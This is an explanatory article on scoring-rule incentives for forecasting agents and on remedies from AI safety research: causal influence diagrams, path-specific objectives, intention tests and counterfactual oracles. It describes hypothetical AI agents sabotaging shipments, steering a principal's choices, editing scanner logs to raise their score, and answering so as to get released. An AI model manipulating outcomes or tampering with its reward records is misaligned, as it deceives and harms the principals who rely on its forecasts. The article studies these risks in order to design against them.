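# Rules that forbid agents from causing the outcomes they are paid to predict

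## Why pay for accuracy rewards moving the outcome

A forecasting reward is a payment that depends on how closely a forecast matches what later happens. Companies, weather services and tournaments use such rewards to get honest probabilities from people, and AI developers can use the same formulas to train models to make predictions. The formulas work well when forecasters can only watch, but forecasters who can influence the event can also earn more by making it easier to predict. Researchers and market operators have proposed many rules against this. Some hide forecasts from anyone who could react to them, some restrict training to past events, some change the payment formula or charge for influence, and some bar people from betting on things they control. All of these rules address the same incentive, which can be shown with a single shipment and a little algebra.

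### Proper scoring rules and the assumption behind them

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an observed outcome into a number. The principal, the person or organization that asks for the forecast, pays out that number as money or uses it as a training signal. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected score by stating what it believes, and strictly proper if every other statement has a lower expected score. Border points out in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design* that a flat fee is proper. It is not strictly proper, because the forecaster earns the same fee whether it states its belief or makes up a number.

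The idea comes from weather forecasting. W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to forecasts in Western Australia in 1905, although an American colleague objected that the public wanted unequivocal answers. According to Border, Glenn Brier proposed a quadratic score in 1950, I. J. Good proved soon afterwards that a logarithmic score is strictly proper, and in 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy stated without proof what all strictly proper rules have in common.

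McCarthy (1981) described his 1956 paper in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The payments must lead him to report his actual beliefs, and should also lead him to run the experiments that the client would run if the client bore the costs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes the 1956 paper's fourth assumption, that neither the forecaster nor the principal "can influence the predicted event". It adds that most later work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. McCarthy's wording is broader because it also rules out influence through actions unrelated to the forecast.

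The assumption is harmless for a weatherman but fails for a contractor, the subject of the second half of the 1981 letter. McCarthy conjectured there that when a business depends entirely on one contractor's actions, the only way to motivate that contractor fully is to sell them the business.

### One shipment, three probabilities

Suppose a company asks an AI agent for the probability p that a shipment arrives on time, and the true chance is 0.5. The company later pays the agent 1 − (y − p)², a version of Brier's quadratic score, where y = 1 if the shipment arrived on time and y = 0 if it did not.

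An agent that reports 0.5 earns 0.75 whatever happens. An agent that reports 0.7 earns 0.91 if the shipment is on time and 0.51 if it is late, which averages 0.71. In general, if the true chance is q, the expected payment is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The last term is what the agent loses by misreporting, and the agent brings it to zero by reporting p = q. The middle term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the shipment is and is largest at q = 0.5. McCarthy assumes the agent has no control over this term, so the agent can optimize only the honesty of its report.

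An agent that can change q, the chance of the outcome, can earn more. If it raises q to 0.9 and reports 0.9, it earns 0.99 nine times in ten and 0.19 otherwise, an average of 0.91. It also averages 0.91 if it lowers q to 0.1 and reports 0.1. Both averages are 0.16 higher than for honest observation, so the agent profits from influencing the outcome whenever doing so costs it less than 0.16. An agent with complete control earns 1.00.

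The company presumably wants its goods on time, yet it pays as much for an accurate forecast of a certain delay as for an accurate forecast of a certain on-time delivery. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes the general pattern that expected scores rise as the distribution of outcomes becomes more extreme. It gives the worst case for a very capable system: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". The pattern holds for rules that treat the outcomes alike, but an asymmetric rule can make one extreme unattractive to the agent.

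The agent profits only if it both raises the chance and reports the new one. If it raises the chance to 0.9 but still reports 0.5, it still earns 0.75. A manipulating agent therefore has an incentive to report accurately, and an audit of its honesty would find nothing wrong, because shipments it gives a 90 percent chance of arriving do arrive 90 percent of the time.

### Why every strictly proper rule has this feature

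If the agent is free to change the probability of the outcome at no cost, any payment formula that gives it a reason to report honestly also gives it a reason to influence the outcome.

For a fixed report p, the expected payment is a straight line in the true chance q, (1 − p²) + (2p − 1)q. The line for a report of 0.5 is flat at 0.75. The line for 0.9 rises from 0.19 to 0.99, and the line for 0.1 falls from 0.99 to 0.19. An honest agent reports p = q, which puts it on the highest line at that q and gives an expected payment of 1 − q + q². This curve bends upward, so moving q toward 0 or 1 adds more the closer q already is to that end. Raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.01 to the expected payment, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.09.

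For any other strictly proper rule, let S(p, q) be the expected score of reporting p when the true probability is q, and let V(q) = S(q, q) be the best expected score. Let q be the midpoint of two different probabilities a and b.

- Expected scores are averages over outcomes, so V(q) = ½S(q, a) + ½S(q, b).
- The rule is strictly proper, so reporting q when the truth is a, or when it is b, earns less than the truth would: S(q, a) < V(a) and S(q, b) < V(b).
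- Hence V(q) < ½V(a) + ½V(b).

The same steps work for any other mixture of a and b, and the resulting inequality is the definition of a strictly convex function. In the shipment case, where a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the inequality is 0.75 < 0.91. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The best expected score under this rule is about −0.69 at a chance of 0.5 and about −0.33 at 0.9.

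Conversely, every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve, and the expected score of a report is the line that touches the curve at that report. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states the full theorem, which it takes from Gneiting and Raftery.

A strictly convex curve can take the same value at two points, as it does here at 0.1 and 0.9, but it has no flat stretch where the agent would be indifferent over a range of probabilities. The company can tilt the curve by adding a bonus of 1 for on-time arrival. The curve then becomes 1 + q², and the agent never gains by causing a delay, though it still gains by making on-time arrival more likely. Scaling the payments down doesn't help much either, since the gain from influence and the penalty for careless reporting shrink by the same factor.

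### Four kinds of influence

An agent can break McCarthy's assumption along several paths, and a rule that closes one of them may leave the rest open.

A published forecast can influence the outcome only if someone reads it and acts on it. Suppose the agent publishes 0.9, the warehouse keeps a dock free because of it, and the shipment arrives on time nine times in ten. Had the agent published 0.1, the customer would have bought elsewhere, the carrier would have let the shipment run late, and it would have arrived on time only one time in ten. Each forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it is still accurate after its own effect on the event is counted, and each earns 0.91. Researchers call a forecast that changes its own outcome a performative prediction. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) analyzed two classes of models in which an expert's forecast shifts the true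 probability, and found that strictly proper rules no longer make the truthful forecast the best one. It also raises a problem of definition. If every possible forecast changes the chance, the expert cannot avoid influencing the world, so a ban on influence would forbid all forecasts.

An agent can also influence the outcome through other actions, even if nobody reads its prediction. For example, an agent with an email account could write to the carrier to ask for priority or to cancel the pickup. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warned that an in-house market on whether a product will be released successfully may reward sabotage. The action can take very little effort. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes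 Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), people had placed bets on those words in an $84,000 market.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, worked out what happens when many employees can act this way. In their model, traders bet on whether a project will meet its deadline, and each can spend effort to shift the odds. Those with a net bet on success help the project and those betting against it hinder it, so part of their effort cancels out and is wasted. With two equally risk-averse traders, the remaining net push raises the chance of an event that the market considers unlikely and lowers the chance of one it considers likely. The shipment agent does the opposite, pushing toward the nearest certainty. The result depends on particular assumptions about risk and on traders who take the market price as given, which the paper calls perhaps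 unrealistic, but it is a useful warning that the direction of the push depends on the payment scheme.

An agent can influence the outcome through the principal's decision when the principal uses its forecasts to choose between plans. Say the company can send the goods with carrier A, which is on time with probability 0.5, or carrier B, which is on time with probability 0.1, and it picks the carrier with the higher forecast. If the agent reports honestly, the company picks A and the agent earns 0.75. If the agent instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the company picks B, scores an accurate forecast, and pays 0.91. The company never scores the false forecast about A because it doesn't ship with A. Hudson calls this a fundamental conflict of interest, since the agent gains by steering the principal toward predictable actions.

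The remaining path is to influence the resolution record without changing the event. The company learns y from a scanner at the loading dock. If the agent can edit the scanner's log, or persuade the clerk to count late trucks as on time, the record can show nine on-time arrivals in ten while the real rate stays at five in ten. The payment is again 0.91, because the formula uses the recorded y. McCarthy's assumption therefore has to cover the measurement as well as the event.

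In April 2026, French police were investigating suspected tampering with a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. The weather service Météo-France filed a complaint after its technicians had examined sensor data and inspected the station, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an unusual temperature spike had earned a trader thousands of dollars on Polymarket, a prediction market. A lucky coincidence was still possible. If someone did warm the sensor, that changed the recorded temperature without changing the weather in Paris.

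### Causing an event and knowing about it early

Suppose the agent does nothing to the shipment but learns the truck's location at noon. Half the time the location indicates a 0.9 chance of arriving on time, and half the time it indicates a 0.1 chance. The agent reports that chance and earns 0.91 on average, the same as it would earn by manipulating the shipment.

The upward bend in the payment curve that makes influence profitable also makes research profitable. McCarthy's 1956 paper, "Measures of the value of information", was about using payments to get the weatherman to do research. A company that flattened the curve would stop paying for knowledge as well as influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* therefore looks for rules that encourage learning about the event while discouraging manipulation of it, which is harder than doing either alone.

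Information and manipulation are easy to separate in a model. Ottaviani and Sørensen write the log-odds of the project's success as the sum of a trader's prior belief, the evidence in everyone's private signals, and the effect of everyone's manipulations on the project. In practice, an observer sees only the total. The company could compare how often shipments arrive on time with and without the agent. The rate would stay at one half if the agent only had better information, and rise to nine in ten if it sped up every shipment. But an agent that sped up half the shipments and delayed the other half would also pass this check.

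When the outcome is a market price, a better test is whether the price change lasts. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 percent. If traders buy Bitcoin only to win the bet, rather than because they have real news, the price change should soon reverse. Within ten seconds, about a quarter of the movement reversed in windows where the bet had been near even, compared with about a tenth in the others.

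So most of the movement did not reverse in that time, and the test identifies a pattern across thousands of windows but cannot show that any particular trader manipulated the price. A change in the contract provides further evidence. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling on an average price, soon taken over 60 seconds, which makes a last-second push far less effective. The 921 wallets that Dai and colleagues had classed as manipulators made $7.4 million in the suspect windows during the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in an equal period after it. Some fall was to be expected, because the classification selected wallets by their past profits. But the surge in Binance orders also largely disappeared, and that measure does not depend on which wallets are selected.

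Having inside information about an outcome is different from changing it. In November 2026 the *New York Times* raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races. The suspicion was that the trader had inside information, but Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, replied that the trader's wider betting history suggests other explanations. A public market may have good reasons to forbid trading on inside information, but a company that asks an agent about the company's own shipments usually wants the agent to know as much as possible.

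### How a trained model could come to exploit the incentive

A model could come to influence events without anyone telling it to. Developers usually train predictors with gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to bring its forecasts closer to recorded outcomes. Each step treats the outcome as given and ignores any effect the forecast had on it, so training exerts no direct pressure toward influence. Hudson lists ways the behavior could still arise.

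Before replying, the model may consider several forecasts, predict the score each would get, and give the one with the highest predicted score. If its predictions include how the warehouse will react, it will predict a higher score for 0.9 or 0.1 than for 0.5.

Selection among models can have the same effect without any planning. The company might run twenty models for a quarter and keep those with the highest scores. One happens to phrase its forecasts in a way that dispatchers act on, and it averages 0.91 while an honest model averages 0.75. Over a hundred shipments, the random error in its average is only about 0.024, so luck is unlikely to hide the difference, and the company keeps the influential model. Hudson says such pressure can come from population-based training, in which developers repeatedly copy the best-scoring models, and from ordinary economic competition.

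A third possibility arises when a model trained on historical data is put into live use. On old shipments, "report the true chance" and "give whatever answer will score best" lead to the same forecasts, because no forecast can change a delivery that took place last year. Training on those records therefore can't show which rule the model has learned. The two rules lead to different forecasts only once the model is in use and has information that people read its forecasts. Finally, developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient descent, and then the reassurance about recorded outcomes would not apply.

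These arguments are about what could happen, not how often it does, and researchers have begun testing learning systems to find out. Someone designing a reward therefore needs to do more than check that the training formula doesn't mention influence. They also have to ask how the model picks its answers, which models are kept for the next version, and what changes when the model goes from forecasting old records to forecasting live shipments.

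## Drawing the causal paths from the agent to its score

A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and the agent's payoff, with arrows for causal influence. A designer can draw one before training the agent and use it to look for every causal path by which the agent could raise its score. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict what a machine learning system would have reason to do under a given objective.

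### Listing the variables and drawing the arrows

The diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never loop back. Each node is a decision, a payoff or some other variable. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

For the shipment, the company can treat the agent's entire output as one decision, including the forecast, any emails and any changes to files. The payoff is the payment. The other variables are the published forecast, the messages to the carrier, the warehouse's preparations, the choice of carrier, the traffic, the arrival, the scanner log and the customer's mood. The company then considers each pair of variables and draws an arrow from one to the other wherever changing the first would directly change the second if everything else stayed the same.

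In the finished diagram, the agent can reach its payment by these paths:

- Output → forecast → payment. The company scores the forecast, so it cannot do without this path.
- Output → forecast → warehouse → arrival → log → payment. This is influence through the report.
- Output → message → arrival → log → payment. This is influence through other actions.
- Output → forecast → choice of carrier → arrival → log → payment. This is influence through the decision. A further arrow runs straight from the choice of carrier to the payment, because the company scores only the forecast for the carrier it used.
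- Output → log → payment. This is influence through the resolution record.

Traffic affects the arrival, and the agent may see traffic reports, but no arrow leads from its output to the traffic. The arrival also affects the customer's mood, which has no arrow to the payment.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) includes a smaller diagram of this kind for a question-answering system. The answer affects the reward directly, and it also affects the state of the world, because people read it. A counterfactual oracle works by hiding the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world.

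### Which variables the agent has a reason to control

An instrumental control incentive is an agent's reason to influence a variable because doing so raises its payoff. For a single decision, the diagram admits such an incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the payoff.

In the shipment diagram, the forecast, the messages, the warehouse, the choice of carrier, the arrival and the log all pass this test. Traffic fails because the agent cannot affect it. The customer's mood fails because the payment doesn't depend on it, although the agent may well improve that mood by hurrying the truck.

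The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues used a looser definition, under which an agent had an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from doing so, whether or not it could. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even with no means of doing so. Their control incentive covers only variables that the agent's decision can affect.

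The exact definition compares two payoffs. Let U be the payoff under an optimal policy, where a policy is a rule that turns what the agent knows into a decision. Let U(X←d) be the payoff if the agent still followed that policy but the variable X took the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

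E[U(X←d)] ≠ E[U].

Suppose an email to the carrier is free and raises the chance of on-time arrival from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent sends it, reports 0.9 and earns 0.91 on average. If it reported 0.9 but the truck arrived as it would have without the email, it would earn 0.59 on average. These averages differ, so the agent has an incentive to control the arrival. The same holds if it cancels the pickup and reports 0.1.

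One direction of the path criterion has a short proof. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X would be the same under any other decision. If no path leads from X to the payoff, changing X does not change the payoff. The two expectations are equal in either case. For the other direction, Carey and colleagues construct an example for any diagram with a path from the decision through X to the payoff. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and the payoff equals the decision, so an agent that chooses 1 would lose its whole payoff if X took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0.

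The example proves only that some set of numbers creates an incentive, and the shipment numbers may not. Suppose sending the email carries a penalty of 0.2, more than the 0.16 the agent could gain. The agent then does best to send nothing and report 0.5, which scores 0.75 whether the truck is on time or late. It has no incentive to control the arrival, even though the path is still in the diagram.

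Now suppose the chance without an email is 0.6. The agent reports 0.6 and earns 0.76, and it still sends no email, because sending one would leave it with 0.71. But if the trucks arrived as they would have with an email, its report of 0.6 would earn 0.82, so it does have an incentive under the definition. An agent can therefore have this incentive without acting on it. The graph alone doesn't show whether it will act, and Everitt and colleagues note that the graph doesn't help compare the strength of different incentives.

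When an agent acts many times, analysts can fix a policy for its later actions and examine one action at a time. *MONA* (2025) does this, using the path criterion to compare two training schemes. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its total reward over many steps, so at each action the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. The paper's alternative trains each action only on the current step's reward and an overseer's approval, so the incentive stops at the current step.

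### Paying as if the agent had left a variable alone

Once the company has found a path it dislikes, the obvious remedy is to remove an arrow, for example by taking away the agent's email account. But some arrows have to stay, such as the one from the forecasts to the warehouse, because there would be little point in buying forecasts that the warehouse staff didn't read. In such cases, the company can change how it calculates the payment.

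Everitt and colleagues considered a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Such a system has an incentive to change its users' opinions if that makes clicks easier to get. They suggested instead rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from each user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would earn it nothing.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this into a general method. They call a variable delicate if designers would find it hard to specify a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it. The method works as follows:

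1. Mark the delicate variable. For the shipment, the company can mark the scanner log, since the arrival affects the payment only through the log.
2. Choose a default action, such as publishing nothing and sending no messages.
3. Work out what the log would have recorded under the default action.
4. Calculate the payment from the agent's actual forecast and this hypothetical log entry.
5. Train or pay the agent on the result.

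If the chance of on-time arrival under the default action is 0.5, a report of p earns 0.75 − (p − 0.5)² on average. With one carrier and free emails, the choices compare like this:

| Agent's output | True chance of on-time arrival | Ordinary payment | Path-specific payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email, report 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ask for priority, report 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Cancel the pickup, report 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
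| Ask for priority, report 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The agent no longer gains by moving the truck. Editing the log doesn't help either, because the payment doesn't depend on the real log. If the company also chooses between carriers, it has to mark that choice too, since it affects which forecast the company scores.

The method can still reward knowledge. An agent that learns the truck's location at noon didn't put the truck there, so the hypothetical log entry still depends on the location, and the agent still averages 0.91. In principle, a path-specific payment can reward an agent for learning about an event without rewarding it for causing the event, which a strictly proper rule applied to the real outcome cannot do.

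In practice, nobody observes the hypothetical log entry. If the company uses its historical average of 0.5 instead, an agent that knows the location and reports 0.9 will earn only 0.59, and it will do better by ignoring what it knows. The estimate has to use everything the agent knew about the truck while leaving out anything the agent did to it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that experiments cannot identify these quantities when effects play out over more than one time step, although designers can calculate them in a simulator. As approximations, they suggest simulating a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how the variable usually changes, or freezing it at its starting value. Each removes the incentive as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's output, even if the estimate is inaccurate.

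Such a rule also makes the forecast less useful to the principal. Suppose the warehouse reacts to any forecast by freeing a dock, which raises the chance of on-time arrival to 0.7. The agent still earns most by reporting 0.5, the chance if it had published nothing. That number is wrong for a customer who wants to know how likely the goods are to arrive on time.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. If the designers instead calculate rewards as if the person stayed on the path, the agent takes the long path and collects 1. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it can still adapt to changes but has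 no reason to cause them.

A comment on the Alignment Forum gives an example closer to prediction. A recommender shows each user up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves after not clicking on one. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post 40 percent of the time, but anyone who clicks becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on every later panda post. Showing pandas brings 2 clicks on average and showing cats brings about 0.97, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. An agent that must calculate as if opinions never changed expects only about 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats.

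The 2022 paper also includes an experiment with simulated recommenders, ten types of user and ten types of article. Every ten steps, the best recommenders replaced the worst. Marking users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy. All three approximations performed about equally well and added less than 15 percent to the training time. The recommenders could still build loyalty by serving users well, because the researchers had not marked loyalty as delicate.

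Designers can apply the same idea to an agent's off switch. *Human Control* (2023) describes a method called causal indifference, in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but plans as if it could not affect the chance of receiving one. The paper treats this as a special case of a path-specific objective.

### Testing whether an agent meant to cause an outcome

The path criterion identifies what an agent could have a reason to control. An investigator may have a narrower question, such as whether the agent sent an email to hurry the truck. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome with its action if a different action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

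In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He may have known that the fire would destroy the car, but he did not intend that, because he would still have lit it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Suppose the email costs the agent 0.01. The agent sends it, reports 0.9 and earns 0.90 on average. If it had sent nothing and reported 0.9, but the trucks had arrived exactly as they would have with the email, it would have earned 0.91. That is at least as good, so the agent intended the on-time arrivals. The full definition excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway, so this applies only to the four shipments in ten that were on time because of the email. If the carrier bumped another customer's parcel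 to make room, the agent did not intend that.

A forecast is harder to judge, because it can affect the outcome and is also what the company scores. Suppose the agent sends no emails and raises the trucks' chance of arriving to 0.9 by publishing 0.9. If the chance had been 0.9 whatever the agent published, reporting 0.9 would still have earned more than any other report. By the simple test, the agent therefore did not intend to influence the arrivals.

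The full definition can detect that the arrivals were part of the agent's reason, since it uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would have made another action as good. But the company has to draw the forecast as two variables, the number the warehouse reads and the number the company scores. Suppose that publishing 0.5 would have left the chance at 0.5. If the agent publishes 0.5 and only the arrivals are guaranteed, it earns 0.75. If only the scored number is guaranteed to be 0.9, it earns 0.59. With both guaranteed, it earns 0.91, as much as before, so the arrivals were part of its reason. Whether the test detects influence through the report can therefore depend on how detailed the diagram is.

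Ward and colleagues prove that the same path criterion applies to intention as to the control incentive. If the diagram is correct and has no such path, the agent cannot have intended the outcome. If there is a path, whether the agent intended the outcome depends on details the graph lacks, namely the particular outcome, the policy the agent actually follows, and what the agent believes.

It also suggests an experiment that doesn't require knowing the agent's objective. The tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behavior. For example, the company could tell the agent that the carrier has already given the shipment priority and see whether it still sends the email.

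The researchers applied this test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When they put the coin right in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so collecting the coin alone was not its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

They also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, it told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was intended to get the user to seek help.

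In another, misleading result, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. A company that tells its agent about a priority shipment runs the same risk, because the message may change more than the one fact it was meant to settle.

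### What behavior reveals about an agent's diagram

What an agent intends depends on the causal diagram as the agent understands it, which may differ from the designer's. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt on recovering that understanding from the agent's choices alone. The theorem covers an agent that chooses almost optimally after every local change to its environment. For almost all diagrams that meet certain regularity conditions, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its payoff. The model's error shrinks to zero as the choices approach the optimum.

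A company can rarely observe its agent under every possible change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what can be learned about an agent by observing it in a single environment. In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients, and doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by a second drug. Two different causal models fit everything the AI has seen. Under one, the first treatment succeeds for 80 percent of these new patients and the second for 20 percent. Under the other, the rates are 40 and 80 percent. The AI's past behavior is consistent with both models, so nobody can predict from it which treatment the AI will choose.

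Bellot and colleagues also give an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice in a new situation. The condition is easier to meet if the situation was common in the data. For the shipment agent, the new situation might be that people read its forecasts. If almost none of the recorded forecasts had readers, the condition fails and the observer can't rule out any choice, including manipulation.

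Attempts to infer beliefs and goals directly have had modest results so far. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trained a model to infer them from agents' paths. Editing an inferred belief halfway along a path moved the model's predictions in the expected direction, but the effects were small. For agents in the training data, the effects fell to borderline statistical significance once the analysis treated each agent as a single observation.

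Software can also do some of the drawing. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that builds an influence diagram from a causal graph and a list of what contributes value. Someone still has to supply the causal graph, which is the hard part for a company that doesn't know what its agent can reach. Researchers still draw diagrams by hand for theory. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to define the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

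### Where a diagram can mislead

A diagram that omits an arrow can hide an incentive. Suppose the company takes away the agent's email account and hides its forecasts from everyone until the truck has arrived. The only path left in the diagram runs from the forecast to the payment. But if the agent can still write to the folder that holds the scanner log, it can report 1, record an on-time arrival and earn 1.00 every time.

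Such arrows can be hard to foresee. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues cites a demonstration that a certain sequence of moves in *Super Mario World* can make the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own score. Few designers would have drawn an arrow from the controller to the scoring program. When the structure is uncertain, the paper suggests repeating the analysis for several possible diagrams, since it is quick. A single diagram is also poorly suited to showing arrows that appear or disappear over time, for example if the agent gains a new password halfway through the quarter.

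Coarse variables cause a different problem. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, imagine a mobile game in which an AI picks opponents for new players. A newcomer who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to overrate the mace and learns how to fight with one. The designers tell the AI to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed. But its data include no player who learned to use the mace without coming to overrate it, so it can explain the data equally well by assuming that skill drives purchases. If it does, it predicts the same sales as before and goes on promoting the mace.

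The shipment example has the same weakness. Suppose the company marks the freed dock as delicate, but every high forecast also leads the warehouse to call in extra staff. A model trained on these records could attribute all the on-time arrivals to the staff. If the company then calculated the payment as if the dock had stayed busy, the manipulating agent would still earn 0.91. Marking the log instead avoids this problem, but the company would again have to estimate a log entry that nobody has seen. Carey and colleagues had already cautioned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can stand in for another.

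Even a complete diagram describes only an agent that chooses optimally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls it "a separate empirical question" whether a learned system recognizes and acts on an incentive in a model. A trained forecaster may never discover that emails speed up trucks. It may also keep a habit it learned in training that its current payment no longer rewards.

An agent with no incentive to influence something can still influence it by accident. In the recommender experiment, users' preferences drifted under every method, and drifted somewhat even with random recommendations, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only for stable variables, meaning ones that rarely come to harm unless someone tries to manipulate them. They know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

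*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader definition of incentive for this reason. Its example is an agent rewarded only for behaving randomly, whose random behavior happens to push a person's preferences in a consistent direction. The push is a side effect under the usual definition but an incentive to influence under the broader one.

The last row of the payment table shows how this could happen with shipments. An agent that asks the carrier for priority and reports 0.5 earns 0.75, the same as it would by staying silent. If the agent learned from office correspondence that a helpful assistant chases up late deliveries, the path-specific payment gives it no reason to stop.

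## Scoring only the predictions that nobody reads

A path-specific payment depends on a log entry that nobody has seen, but the company can observe what happens without a forecast by withholding some forecasts at random. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system that works this way. It gets a reward only in randomly chosen cases in which nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this rule in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for a pessimistic scenario. In it, an AI can only answer questions but is so capable that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. The rule makes that answer worthless to the AI. It also removes the milder incentive to publish whichever forecast makes a shipment most predictable.

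### The procedure

1. The company asks a question that a machine can check later, such as whether a shipment will arrive by Friday. The agent puts its answer in a sealed store.
2. A random draw decides whether an erasure event occurs, say with probability 0.01. The agent doesn't know the result when it answers.
3. If an erasure event occurs, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, reads it from a source chosen in advance, and pays the agent by a proper scoring rule. The episode then ends.
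4. If no erasure event occurs, the company pays zero and ends the episode immediately. Only then does anyone read the answer.

Everitt and colleagues drew the two cases as separate causal influence diagrams. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so nothing in the diagram affects it. When the machine scores the answer, no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The agent therefore never has both a reason to influence the event and a way to do so through its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) combines the two cases in one diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, and the reward depends only on the other.

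The agent must not be able to predict the draw that decides whether people read its answer. If it could predict that they would, every possible answer would score zero and it would have no incentive to answer honestly. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a version of the rule for supervised learning that chooses which cases to score after the system has answered. He doubts that researchers will ever need a cryptographic random number generator to make that choice unpredictable.

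### Why the agent forecasts an unread world

Let F be the quantity in question, o the agent's answer, and S a proper scoring rule. Let I_E be 1 if the erasure event E occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

The cases without an erasure contribute nothing, so the expected reward is P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]. The random draw fixes P(E), and the agent's answer cannot change it. When E occurs nobody reads o, so F has the same distribution whatever the agent answered. With the quadratic score 1 − (F − o)², the expected score in an erased case is

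1 − Var(F | E) − (o − E(F | E))².

The agent maximizes this by answering o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. The answer has no effect here on the variance term, which made influence profitable in the shipment example.

Armstrong and O'Rourke allow any score of the form g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is a strictly convex, differentiable function. Every such score is strictly proper, so the best answer is still o = E(F | E).

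In the earlier warehouse example, the warehouse's reactions make a forecast of 0.9 or 0.1 come true. Suppose the chance of on-time arrival is 0.5 if nobody reads the forecast. A counterfactual oracle that reports 0.9 then averages 0.59 in the erased cases instead of 0.91, because the warehouse never saw the forecast. A report of 0.5 averages 0.75. At a 1 percent erasure rate, the average payments per question are 0.0059 and 0.0075. The company can multiply all payments by 100 to restore their usual size without changing which answer is best.

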